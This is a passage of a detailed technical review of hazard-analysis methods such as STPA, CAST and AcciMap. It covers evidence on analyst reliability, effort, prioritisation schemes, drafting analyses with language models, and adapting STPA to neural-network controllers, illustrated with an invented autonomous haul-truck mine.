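The weakness of McCormack and colleagues' design matters because two people using the same method often get different results. The most detailed evidence comes from analyses of past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2023) had 30 practitioners analyse the Tempe crash with AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that links the causes of an accident to a network of tasks. The same practitioners repeated the analyses four weeks later.

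The researchers gave participants a list of contributory factors and, for CAST and AcciNet, a finished diagram of the system, so participants did not have to investigate anything. They only had to decide where each factor belonged, and then classify it or, in AcciMap, draw its links to other factors.

Even so, people often disagreed with their own earlier work. The average MCC between a person's first and second analyses ranged from 0.47 to 0.49 across the methods. When ten experienced participants were compared with one another, the median MCC was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. The least reliable part of AcciMap was its arrows, which are often what a reader takes away from the diagram. When one analyst drew a link between two factors, another analyst drew the same link only about a quarter of the time.

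CAST's lead is statistically significant, but the tasks were not equally difficult. Participants had to place 17 factors in CAST and 37 in AcciMap. For CAST, they also had a ready-made control structure, and the researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if each person had drawn their own. However, they cite an earlier comparison of four analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea that also found more agreement with CAST. The causes that analysts identified overlapped by 65 per cent with CAST and 38 per cent with AcciMap.

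Analysts who agree can still be wrong if they share a mistake. In an earlier test, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared results from the same three methods with an expert analysis. All three did moderately well, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

An STPA analyst has a harder task than these participants had, because the analyst must identify the possible causes and has no accident to study. There is no obvious reason to expect analysts to agree more on loss scenarios than on the causes of a well-documented crash.

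Supporters of STPA can reasonably object that such tests mostly measure beginners. Most of the 30 participants had little or no previous expertise in the methods, and they received about six hours of training in all. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team should include a facilitator, usually with years of experience in leading large projects, and that success is otherwise limited. None of these studies tested such a team. But if supporters blame every poor result on the facilitator, no result can count against the method. Results from beginners are also relevant because many companies will have to start with them.

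One way to cope with the variation is to combine several people's analyses. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but pooling their analyses significantly improved validity. This may be because different analysts miss different risks. In the invented mine, two analysts who each find 12 of the 20 credible risks will together find about 17 if their misses are independent.

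Pooling also combines the analysts' mistakes. Two analysts with six false alarms each could produce as many as 12, and somebody has to examine every one. Hulme and colleagues warn in their 2023 study that combining unreliable analyses adds noise along with useful findings. For a mine with a few hundred entries to check, finding five more real hazards may justify the extra work. A team with several thousand entries might overlook the important hazards.

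### Nobody has the full list of hazards

All these scores depend on the benchmark, and in hazard analysis nobody can be sure that the benchmark is right. A radar operator's blip can eventually be confirmed as an aircraft or ruled out, but a hazard that has never caused an accident may be imaginary or may still cause one.

Dallat and colleagues ran into this problem. The first two authors had developed the expert analysis, and other specialists had reviewed it. When experts looked at the participants' false alarms, they concluded that some might be credible risks. An analyst who finds a hazard that the benchmark lacks therefore gets a lower score, although finding such hazards is the purpose of the exercise. In the invented example, if four of the six false alarms were real hazards, the analyst would have found 16 real hazards instead of 12, and the benchmark would have been missing at least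 four. Benchmark scores are best for measuring how well people reproduce what experts already know.

Later accidents are a more objective standard, and the cooling-system and engine cases used them. But accidents reveal only the hazards that have already caused trouble, which may be a small and unusual sample. Checking predictions against accidents also doesn't measure false alarms. A team could list every conceivable mishap and later claim to have predicted whichever one happened, so a fair test would limit the length of the list or make the team rank its entries in advance.

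Researchers could also plant flaws in a design and see which teams find them. They would then know some of the flaws the teams should find, but the result would depend on which kind they planted, because STPA is suited to finding missing requirements and FMEA to finding weak parts such as springs. A mixture of both kinds, chosen by someone who does not know which methods the teams will use, would make a fairer test than any in the studies above.

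### Judgements open to inspection

Some supporters would say that agreement between analysts matters less than whether others can check their reasoning. Participants in the FAA evaluation thought STPA could produce results that engineers, pilots and flight testers could review more easily. They also rated it stronger for documenting assumptions about people and software. If the haul-truck analysis wrongly states that the road-map editor can see on the screen whether a junction has signs, a member of the sign crew who reads it can point out the mistake. The same person would find it much harder to challenge a probability for "editor error" in a fault tree.

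This openness is an advantage, but it helps reviewers find mistakes more than omissions. A reviewer can spot a doubtful entry or an empty cell in the table of unsafe control actions, but will find it much harder to notice that nobody considered a water cart coming the other way. Reviewers can also inspect an FMEA worksheet, so the advantage over older methods is a matter of degree.

Regulators also need to be able to review an STPA analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt found that the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to prepare a submission based on STPA. FAA staff lacked specific enough criteria for reviewing such a submission, and they did not have enough experience with the method to know what competence to expect from the analysts. The participants also pointed out that companies have little reason to show regulators what they found with a new method, because new concerns could delay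 certification and attract additional scrutiny.

FAA staff recommended having a joint agency and industry team apply STPA to a suitable project with an expert facilitator, and then judging the results against regulatory objectives. If a second team applied the standard process to the same project without seeing the first team's work, the trial could also show how many hazards each method missed.

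## How much work is an analysis, and can it be automated?

A trial like that should also record the hours each team spends, because the reported effort for an STPA ranges from about 50 hours to several months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites Falzone and Thomas's description of a pilot at Google in 2021 in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. If part-time meant half-time, that is about five person-months. In a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers gave a lower figure, "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", and said they had found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems. The pilot probably took longer partly because the engineers were still learning the method.

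The article uses a 2021 outage at Google to illustrate what such an analysis looks for. A Google program automatically cuts the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. It received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service and scheduled a cut. The program waited several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody was notified, and the service did not have enough quota when the cut took effect. Engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but understood its input data less well. STPA's questions about wrong and missing feedback lead to both the incorrect usage figure and the missing notice, though the engineers explaining this already knew about the outage.

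The 50-hour figure comes from *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of MIT PSAS workshop slides. Two facilitators and a programme owner met for about an hour a week over four months to analyse a programme that curated training materials on generative AI. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

All these figures apply only if somebody already knows the method or has time to learn it. Google began training in 2021 with a class of 40, found that a two-day workshop was not enough, and developed its own course. Drawing control structures was particularly difficult and took time, experience and expert guidance. A company can build up such experience. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) reports that Barroso had spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of Google's critical systems.

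### From 317 unsafe control actions to 56 gaps

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what an analysis produces. It covers electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs), which are meant to carry a few passengers over cities. The team analysed flights between London Heliport and Silverstone with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. They assumed a pilot on board and no autonomous flight, and left out the aircraft's internal design. STPA specialists did the analysis, while regulators, air traffic managers, operators and helicopter pilots supplied and checked the facts.

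The team drew five control structures, from regulatory preparation to landing, and identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysis needs a cell for each command under each type of unsafe control action, so fifty commands and the usual four types give 200 cells to fill in. This team split the types into seven, which would give 350 cells for the same fifty commands. One cell can also hold several contexts.

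In step 4, the team analysed only the 110 highest-ranked unsafe control actions, finding 377 causal factors and writing 432 requirements. At the same rate, all 317 unsafe control actions would have produced about 1,250 requirements. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) reduced the 432 requirements to 202 by removing duplicates. Elizebeth's team ended with 124 distinct high-priority requirements, of which experts judged 56 to be gaps in existing regulations, policies or procedures. Twenty-seven of those gaps also applied to helicopters already flying, so the regulator had reason to act on them before eVTOLs began carrying passengers.

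Chen and colleagues say that analyzing something as complex as a helicopter operation or the whole system around self-driving vehicles can produce up to a few thousand requirements, which someone then has to prioritize.

### Ranking without probabilities

El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, devised the ranking for the eVTOL project. It works as follows:

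1. Stakeholders divide each of five losses into four degrees and rank the 20 resulting outcomes. Total fatalities score 20, complete loss of the aircraft 17, complete loss of customer satisfaction 16 and minor injuries 10. Each unsafe control action takes the score of its worst outcome.
2. Analysts rank the controllers by their height in the control structure, from 6 for the regulator to 1 for the pilot.
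3. They multiply the two ranks.
4. Aviation experts separately score each unsafe control action from 1 to 3 for disruption, criticality, difficulty of detection and effect on other organisations, and 0 or 1 for likelihood. Analysts rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1, using (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest), and add up the results.
5. A computer varies the experts' scores at random by up to 10 per cent and ranks the list again, 1,000 times. An item's expert score is its average rank plus the standard deviation of its ranks, so a low score means high priority.
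6. The product from step 3 and the expert score place each item on a five-by-five matrix, which gives its priority.

The published examples include these four:

| Unsafe control action | Outcome rank | Controller rank | Product | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control gives a wrong clearance when other aircraft are close | 20 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Pilot requests landing too late, in poor visibility at a busy aerodrome | 20 | 1 | 20 | 59 |
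| Regulator issues a certificate too late and no other aircraft is available | 12 | 6 | 72 | 209 |
| Regulator approves a scheduled flight weeks late | 4 | 6 | 24 | 209 |

A late certificate that loses money and goodwill has a product more than three times that of a pilot's error that could kill everyone aboard. The late approval, which at worst spoils part of a mission, also has a higher product than the pilot's error. Multiplying ranks is a problem because they give an order but not the distances between items. It treats total fatalities as exactly twice as bad as minor injuries, so minor injuries due to the aircraft's operator (10 × 2) count the same as total fatalities due to the pilot (20 × 1).

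El Badaoui and colleagues defend the controller rank, arguing that a regulator's mistake can affect many operators and flights at once. That is fair, but it hardly applies to one late certificate, and they acknowledge that a single rank for each controller may be wrong for particular actions. In these examples the experts' scores make the order more sensible, but the ranking then depends on expert opinion, whose subjectivity the scheme was meant to reduce.

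The scoring also brings back likelihood. An expert gives a 1 if no existing regulation deals with the problem and it is likely to occur, and a 0 if a regulation does and it is unlikely. El Badaoui and colleagues distinguish this from a probability based on past data, which does not exist for eVTOLs. The score is still a guess about likelihood, and its two values leave no place for a danger covered by a rule that people often ignore. Marking an item down because a rule exists is also hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's advice to keep items that already have a safeguard. The experts also have to guess before anyone has worked out, in step 4, how the unsafe control action could come about.

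The simulation does little to correct these problems. Two experts disagreed about which of two unsafe control actions was more dangerous. The simulation varies each score by at most 10 per cent, whereas lowering a score from 3 to 2 changes it by 33 per cent. A likelihood of 0 stays at 0 in all 1,000 runs, because the variation is a percentage of the score. The scheme also gives each average rank a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±1.96σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of runs. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 would make the interval ten times narrower without adding any information about the aircraft.

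So ranking brings back the guesses. A team with 317 entries and a deadline may have no better option, and written scores at least let a pilot object to them. But in this project, unsafe control actions with a low rank got no loss scenarios, so the quality of the guesses matters a good deal. A cruder rule would put everything that can kill somebody ahead of everything else, and use expert opinion only within each group. Six of the ten published examples, including the pilot's late request, would go into the upper group.

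Chen and colleagues also rank the requirements. They give a weight of 0.4 to the type of fix (designing the cause out scores highest, training and signs lowest), 0.3 to whether existing regulations lack the requirement, and 0.15 each to low cost and quick implementation. They then multiply the total by a danger score carried over from the unsafe control action. The result may be a sensible order for doing the work, but it doesn't rank the requirements by danger, and a danger score of zero makes the final score zero however severe the outcome. Four of their 15 example requirements have a danger score of 0.00, although their products of outcome and controller rank, at 140 and 160, are among the highest in the set.

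### Drafting with language models

Filling in hundreds of cells is slow and repetitive, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Qi and colleagues made an early attempt in a case study with ChatGPT. Later projects have automated much more of the method, and some have added checks on the automation.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model suggested stakeholders, losses, hazards, safeguards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and people chose among them. The process produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 stakeholders. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

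The researchers judged the results themselves, and were pleased to find hazards they would not otherwise have thought of, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions. But several of the published entries are poor by the *STPA Handbook*'s rules. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution instead of a dangerous state. Another hazard, that the app does not personalise its recommendations effectively, only restates the loss it is supposed to lead to, "lack of personalization". An experienced facilitator would send both back for revision, but the developers whom Hong and colleagues want to help may not have one.

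Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), from the University of Toronto and its solar car club, judged the output differently in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They built free software in which language models complete parts of an analysis and help trace the links between them. They tested it on real STPA models by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. Existing models are a useful standard for routine completion, but they cannot show whether the software would find a hazard that the people who made them missed.

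By 2026, language models were also generating loss scenarios, the part of the analysis that depends most on imagination. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used one instance of a model to generate candidate scenarios for every unsafe control action and another to sort them into groups. The paper warns that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage, so it presents the groups as candidates, not a complete list.

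*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool with the most safeguards. Cody Fleming, who developed STECA, is a co-author. The paper lists familiar failures of language models in this work: citing safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, writing constraints too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), and giving confident verdicts without a second opinion. In the tool, the model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary code then creates a cell for each combination of a command and one of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill the cell or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards. If any check finds an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

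This prevents the model from skipping a cell, and the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the cells come from a control structure that the model wrote. If the model left the road-map editor out of the control structure for the haul-truck mine, there would be no cells for releasing a road, and the table would look complete even though it omitted the unsigned junction.

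Running several models and comparing their answers might expose such an omission, but models that agree may have left out the same thing, and their agreement is hard to measure. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the models gave the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues now divide the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and count 0.4 or more as a match. "Editor releases unmarked road" and "planner opens unsigned road" share one of seven distinct words, so they score 0.14 and don't match. Using a program that compares meanings instead raised the match rates by 43 to 61 percentage points.

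Tetteh and colleagues also gave the model 21 written principles, such as writing measurable constraints and not inventing facts. These raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 adversarial test cases, which is good evidence that the model behaves better but not that it finds hazards better. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 principles and a weaker pair recovered only 12, so drafts will probably improve as models do.

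In *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark based on the car industry's method of hazard analysis and risk assessment, models often identified the main malfunction but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a curve, a slippery surface, poor visibility or nearby traffic. The same omissions would seriously weaken an STPA analysis, since "the truck brakes too gently" is of little use to an engineer who isn't also told about the slope and the vehicle in the truck's path.

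The models also misjudged how well a driver could avoid harm. The car industry's method combines that judgement with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to set the safety level a function must meet, so one wrong answer can change the level. A team hoping to have a model rank its 317 unsafe control actions therefore has reason to be cautious.

### Will people notice what is missing?

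Automated drafting moves the work to the reviewers. Reading Hong and colleagues' 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take about 19 hours. Merging them into 50 groups makes the review manageable, but reviewers may never see a hazard that the model put in the wrong group.

Missing entries are a greater worry than wrong ones, because reviewers find it easier to correct a wrong entry than to notice a missing one. A long, tidy and mostly correct list may also make them less vigilant. The operator in the Tempe crash was monitoring a system that usually worked, and people in that position miss more failures when failures are rare. It is unclear whether safety analysts accept incomplete lists for the same reason, because direct experiments seem to be lacking.

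In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, engineers describe STPA as a human-driven process, though they are adapting it to be more practical and efficient. One way to keep it human-driven is to have people draw the control structure before they see the model's version, and then use the model to challenge theirs. This saves less work, but the people who know the mine get a chance to name the road-map editor before they see a finished table and assume nobody is missing.

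The effect would also be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same documents, and give one group a model's list for the mine with every mention of the unsigned junction deleted. If fewer analysts with the list thought of the junction, the list would have led some of them to miss a hazard that had already put a water cart driver in the path of a truck.

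## Do the methods still work when the controller is learned?

The haul-truck analysis has assumed that engineers can explain how the truck's software works. Suppose the obstacle detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Engineers train it on recordings in which people have marked the vehicles, boulders and pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until its outputs mostly match the marks. The detector passes a list of objects to the truck's hand-written planning software, which determines when to brake.

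A team that repeats the STPA with this detector can keep most of steps 1 and 2 but will have difficulty with steps 3 and 4.

### What carries over

A death is the same loss, and a truck too close to a crewed vehicle is the same hazard, whatever software is running. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. The hazards it lists are defined without reference to the network, and include flying too close to another aircraft, leaving the permitted airspace and manoeuvring hard enough to hurt the pilot.

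The outer control structure also stays the same when the controller is learned. The road-map editor still releases roads, the control room still assigns routes, and if the editor cannot see whether a junction has signs, that is a problem regardless of the detector.

A US Air Force test squadron relied on this before the first flights, in July 2023, of a large uncrewed aircraft under the control of neural networks. As Bowers and Thomas (2024) explain in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, the analysts did not try to understand the networks. They assumed that the AI could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it would cope. They found three weaknesses:

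- Limiters kept each command within a maximum, but allowed dangerous combinations of commands and oscillations that grew from one command to the next.
- An automatic cut-off had altitude and speed bounds that testers could not easily change, so they could not test it without flying the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot's display showed "autonomy mode", which did not always mean that the network was in control.

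These findings are useful, and the team didn't have to interpret any weights to reach them. But the aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team had to address some of the problems with extra test procedures.

### A filter around the network

Hobbs and colleagues describe a more capable safeguard than a limiter. Their filter checks each command from the network and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. It outputs the command u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², where u_des is the network's command, subject to safety conditions that depend on u and the aircraft's current state.

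The haul truck can illustrate such a condition if we suppose that a network also controls its brakes. Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the truck's speed and a its maximum deceleration. Ignoring any delay, the truck's margin is h = d − v²/2a, the distance left over if it brakes fully now. The filter has to act before h reaches zero, so whatever the network commands, it requires that h shrink no faster than kh per second, where k is a constant that the designers choose. The truck must therefore decelerate at a rate of at least a(1 − kh/v). If a is 2 metres per second squared and k is 1 per second (both invented), a truck at 40 km/h may coast at 42 metres from the obstacle, must decelerate at 1 metre per second squared or more at 36 metres, and must brake fully at 31 metres.

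But the filter needs a correct value for d. In the proposed flight test, it would monitor the states of both aircraft separately from the network. At the mine, trackers on crewed vehicles could supply d, but boulders and some visitors' vehicles have no trackers. If d comes from the learned detector and the detector misses a water cart, the filter will calculate that the truck has ample room and let it continue.

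Treating the AI as a black box that could do anything also stops being practical here. If the truck's only detector could falsely report a clear road at any time, no useful speed would be safe. The mine operator has to assume that the detector usually works, so somebody has to find out when it doesn't.

### No rule to read, and too many contexts to list

In step 4, an analyst examines a controller's process model and its rule for choosing actions. Bowers and Thomas illustrate this with an uncrewed aircraft that abandons a landing even though it is too low on fuel to try again. The software had inferred a strong crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude, and its rule was to abort immediately in a strong crosswind. Writing down the process model and the rule makes the mistakes easy to see, since the wind at the landing site may be different and the rule ignores fuel.

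A neural network has no such written rule. In T-1, the truck's software does not brake when a crewed vehicle is in its path. The planning software may have a good rule but a false process model, because the detector reported a clear road. An analyst using Thomas's scenario procedure would class this as a feedback problem and look for the cause of the detector's error. The training recordings may have contained few carts that were spraying, or the network may have come to rely on the amber beacon on a cart's roof, which was dirty in this case. The analyst can propose such reasons but cannot confirm or exclude them by reading the network's weights.

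Engineers can, however, test by experiment whether a network depends on irrelevant details. The National Academies recommend altering backgrounds and other such details in test images. Painting out the beacon in a few hundred images would test the second explanation, but it would not reveal a dependence that nobody had suspected.

Step 3 has a related problem. If a handwritten braking rule uses only speed, slope and distance, the analyst can look for unsafe combinations of those three. If the braking depends on a detector that takes in whole images, almost anything visible could affect it, including glare, spray, a new paint colour or the angle of a parked excavator. Ten such conditions with four levels each make more than a million combinations. The analyst can still write "the truck does not brake when a crewed vehicle is in its path", but can't list the conditions under which the detector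 is likely to cause that failure.

### Data collection and training as control loops

If analysts cannot interpret what a network has learned, they can still examine how people chose its training data, but few had done so by 2023. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers on subjects such as cars, ships and robots. Only two covered the development process as well as the system in operation, and all 31 treated the learned model as a single component.

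A control structure for developing the truck's detector might look like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | Choose what to record and how to label it | Conditions at the mine, the detector's past errors |
| Training team | Choose the network's design and settings, start training | Error rates in each condition, gaps in the data |
| Test team | Accept or reject a trained detector | Test results, reports from the pit |
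| Release manager | Install a detector on the trucks | The test team's decision, planned changes at the mine |

The usual steps now apply. One unsafe control action is "The data team does not record spraying water carts when carts spray on roads that trucks use (H-1)". This could happen if the team made its recordings in the wet season, when the carts were parked, and nobody at the mine mentioned that the carts spray every night for the rest of the year. The mine must therefore tell the data team about every kind of vehicle and activity on its roads. Acting on this ordinary STPA finding could prevent a failure that would be very hard to diagnose in the finished network.

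Qi and colleagues demonstrate their version of STPA, called DeepSTPA, on an automatic emergency brake that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the network to earn a higher score, called the reward. One unsafe control action they identify is a developer providing an incomplete reward function, which might penalise collisions but leave out secondary goals.

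DeepSTPA also examines the network layer by layer, but this part is less convincing. One entry concerns an image-processing layer that loses detail because its window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. That can happen, but the entry gives no context in which a particular size becomes unsafe, so a tester could not check it. The remedies for another entry, such as more varied training data and rewards that give more guidance, are standard advice for almost any project of this kind.

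Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, though they acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes longer and costs more. They assigned these ratings themselves, and the ordinary STPA analysis they used for comparison came from another team that had studied only a basic braking system in operation. Ordinary STPA can treat developers, like managers and regulators, as controllers. The survey shows that analysts seldom did this, which is a good reason to remind them but does not show that the method prevented it.

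### PHASE and its three case studies

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) also extends the analysis to development. Its guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), came out of applying STPA to three systems: a linear regression model that warns Dutch clinicians of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program, under development in Canada, that adjusts insulin doses without a human decision, and a family of image generators that artists use to draw storyboards.

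They drew three control structures for each system, covering parts of its development and use. They put the boundaries around these processes rather than around the model because developers choose the data and the design but do not control what the model learns.

In the sepsis case, how the hospital uses the model matters as much as how accurate it is. The model provides feedback if doctors are free to ignore its alarms, but if the hospital requires them to act on an alarm, the model is in effect a controller and a false alarm becomes an unsafe control action. The hospital can make that change without altering the model. Auditors who examine only the model could also find its accuracy acceptable and miss the danger that a doctor will misunderstand or overtrust an alarm.

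Some steps needed more reinterpretation than others. Step 1 needed a broader definition of loss that included loss of patients' privacy and artists' creativity. Step 3 needed little change. In step 4, Rismani and colleagues added scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system does faster than its safeguards change. Updates to ordinary software cause accidents too, so their claim that these scenarios are unique to AI is too strong. The difference is one of degree. An engineer who edits one braking rule can usually tell which situations the edit affects, but retraining a detector to cope better with dust could change its response to any image, including one of a water cart.

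PHASE has had only light testing. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Nobody compared the results with an ordinary STPA of the same systems. A strict facilitator would also question some entries, such as the hazard that a system "does not meet performance requirements", which leaves the analyst to decide what performance is safe.

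### Systems that adapt while they run

Some systems change their own settings in service. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which monitors it, plans changes and applies them. They treat the managing part as a set of controllers that can themselves cause hazards, and sort adaptations into four types. Here is how the types might apply to a truck that adjusts itself to the road:

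| Type | Truck example | Something to check for |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No effect on safety functions | Changes how often the truck uploads its logs | Uploads take computing time away from braking |
| I: Every option is safe in all conditions | Chooses between two speed limits, both low enough for wet roads | Corrupted data introduce another limit |
| II: Some options are safe only in certain conditions | Uses a higher limit on dry roads | News that a water cart has just sprayed arrives late |
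| III: The system works out new options, or nobody can show in advance that they are safe | Calculates a limit from its recent braking | The calculation goes wrong and the fallback limit comes too late |

Diemert and Weber applied their extension of STPA to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater robot, and found 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions respectively. They acknowledge that they did not test whether different analysts would get the same results, or whether the extension finds more than ordinary STPA. The extension also assumes that the managing part has separate components for monitoring, analysing, planning and carrying out changes. A single neural network that did all four jobs would give the analyst much less internal structure to examine.

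Many learned functions do not adapt in this sense, including the detector if its weights stay fixed between software releases. Software that switched between a daytime and a night-time detector would be Type II. A detector that retrained itself during a shift would be Type III, and the team could not analyse or test its future versions in advance.

### RL-STPA: tests in place of explanations

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) depart furthest from the original method in *RL-STPA*. They keep step 1 but divide the system's mission into phases instead of modelling a control structure. They list unsafe actions for each phase under the usual four types. They then disturb the network in a simulator and record when it fails, instead of reasoning about why it might take those actions.

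Their example is a small drone that carries a package through a forest, using lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors. They trained its network for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of its target. The mission had three phases: take-off and travel, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

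The method includes a grid of disturbances:

- **Sensors:** random noise, a delay of up to five frames, and an obstruction covering up to half of the field of view.
- **Motors:** random noise and a lag of up to five time steps.
- **Surroundings:** wind of up to 40 mph, fog and moving obstacles.

A full grid with five levels of each disturbance, excluding moving obstacles, would have 78,125 combinations. At 20 flights per combination, each phase would need about 1.6 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose sampling the more important regions instead. Their reported results cover only obstacle avoidance, with different winds and tree arrangements.

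| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent.

The team concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. The team's results do not support that conclusion. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone completed all 20 flights but broke the minimum separation. Breaking that separation is the first hazard on the team's list, and STPA requires designers to prevent hazards whether or not a collision follows. By that standard, the drone failed the easiest test. The sample is also small. With 20 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

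The tests also do little to explain the failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, but do not establish why the drone made those manoeuvres. They suspected that it had trained with too little wind, so they added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level, and changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles. Better results after retraining would have supported this diagnosis, but they left the retraining results for a later publication.

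They acknowledge other limits. People still choose the phases by judgement, the tests reveal correlations but not causes and may miss rare cases, the method needs a lot of computing, and a simulator may differ from the real world. The strongest wind in the table was faster than the drone's own speed limit of 15 metres per second, so the 40 per cent success rate may reflect the simulator as much as the drone.

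Senczyszyn and colleagues also say that their method could reveal dangers that standard evaluations miss, but they did not compare it with one, and many engineers would test a drone in wind anyway. Because it divides a mission into phases, the method also leaves out the people around the machine. Applied to the haul truck, RL-STPA might well reveal that the detector works poorly in spray, but it would not lead anyone to the road-map editor and the missing signs.

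### What the analysis gives the detector's engineers

For a learned function, STPA can still produce requirements of several kinds. These examples all come from the possibility that the detector misses a spraying water cart:

| Kind of requirement | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Before turning across a lane, the truck must slow until it can stop within the detector's reliable range | How long that range is |
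| Monitoring | The truck must slow down if a tracker shows a vehicle that the detector has not reported | Whether a vehicle without a tracker is there |
| Data | Training and test recordings must include spraying carts at night, from several angles and distances | Whether these are the variations that matter |

The National Academies describe how engineers can quantify the last kind. They train the detector on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy against the amount, and extend the curve to estimate how much data they need to reach a target accuracy. A separate team should specify and collect the test data, so that the training and test sets are less likely to share gaps.

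Even if the requirements are good, evidence that the network meets them has to come from testing, and that evidence belongs in the safety case. Test results apply to the pit only if the recordings vary in all the ways that matter there. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

STPA avoids assigning failure rates to software, which also fits awkwardly with learned functions. A detector that misses some water carts has an error rate, at least for a given mix of conditions, and that rate will never be zero. No detector can therefore fully satisfy the constraint "The detector must not miss a crewed vehicle." The team has to decide how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate, and STPA provides no way to calculate that.

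### Few changes, or a new method?

Rismani and colleagues think STPA needs only targeted adaptations for AI, while Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that a network trained end to end needs a "radically different approach" to the control structure. They disagree partly because they analysed different things. Rismani and colleagues studied how organisations build and use a model, and STPA can describe organisations. Senczyszyn and colleagues wanted to know what one network would do near a tree, which no diagram of controllers can show.

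The argument that the methods need few changes is strongest where an independent safeguard can contain the network, as in the two aircraft projects. Analysts can then concentrate on the safeguard without having to explain the network's behaviour. The argument is weakest where only the network can perceive the danger, because the last part of step 4 then becomes a programme of experiments. STPA can help testers choose the experiments, such as tests with spraying carts at junctions, but calling the whole exercise a hazard analysis makes it sound more complete than it is.

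None of this justifies discarding the control structure, and the evidence for the new versions is thin. Nobody has yet had one team apply an extension and another apply ordinary STPA to the same learned system, although Diemert and Weber suggest a similar trial. Until somebody does, a mine would probably do best to run an ordinary STPA that includes the data and training teams, and to test the detector separately in the conditions the analysis identifies. Moving the loop away from oncoming traffic would also let the mine rely less on the detector, because missing a water cart in the other lane would matter much less.

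## How does a hazard analysis become a case that a system is safe enough?

After an STPA and detector tests, the mine has a list of constraints and a set of test results, and somebody has to decide whether the trucks may run. A document called a safety case usually supports that decision. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) use a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Kelly (2003) described how European regulation had moved away from prescriptive codes, leaving developers and operators to argue that their systems were acceptably safe.

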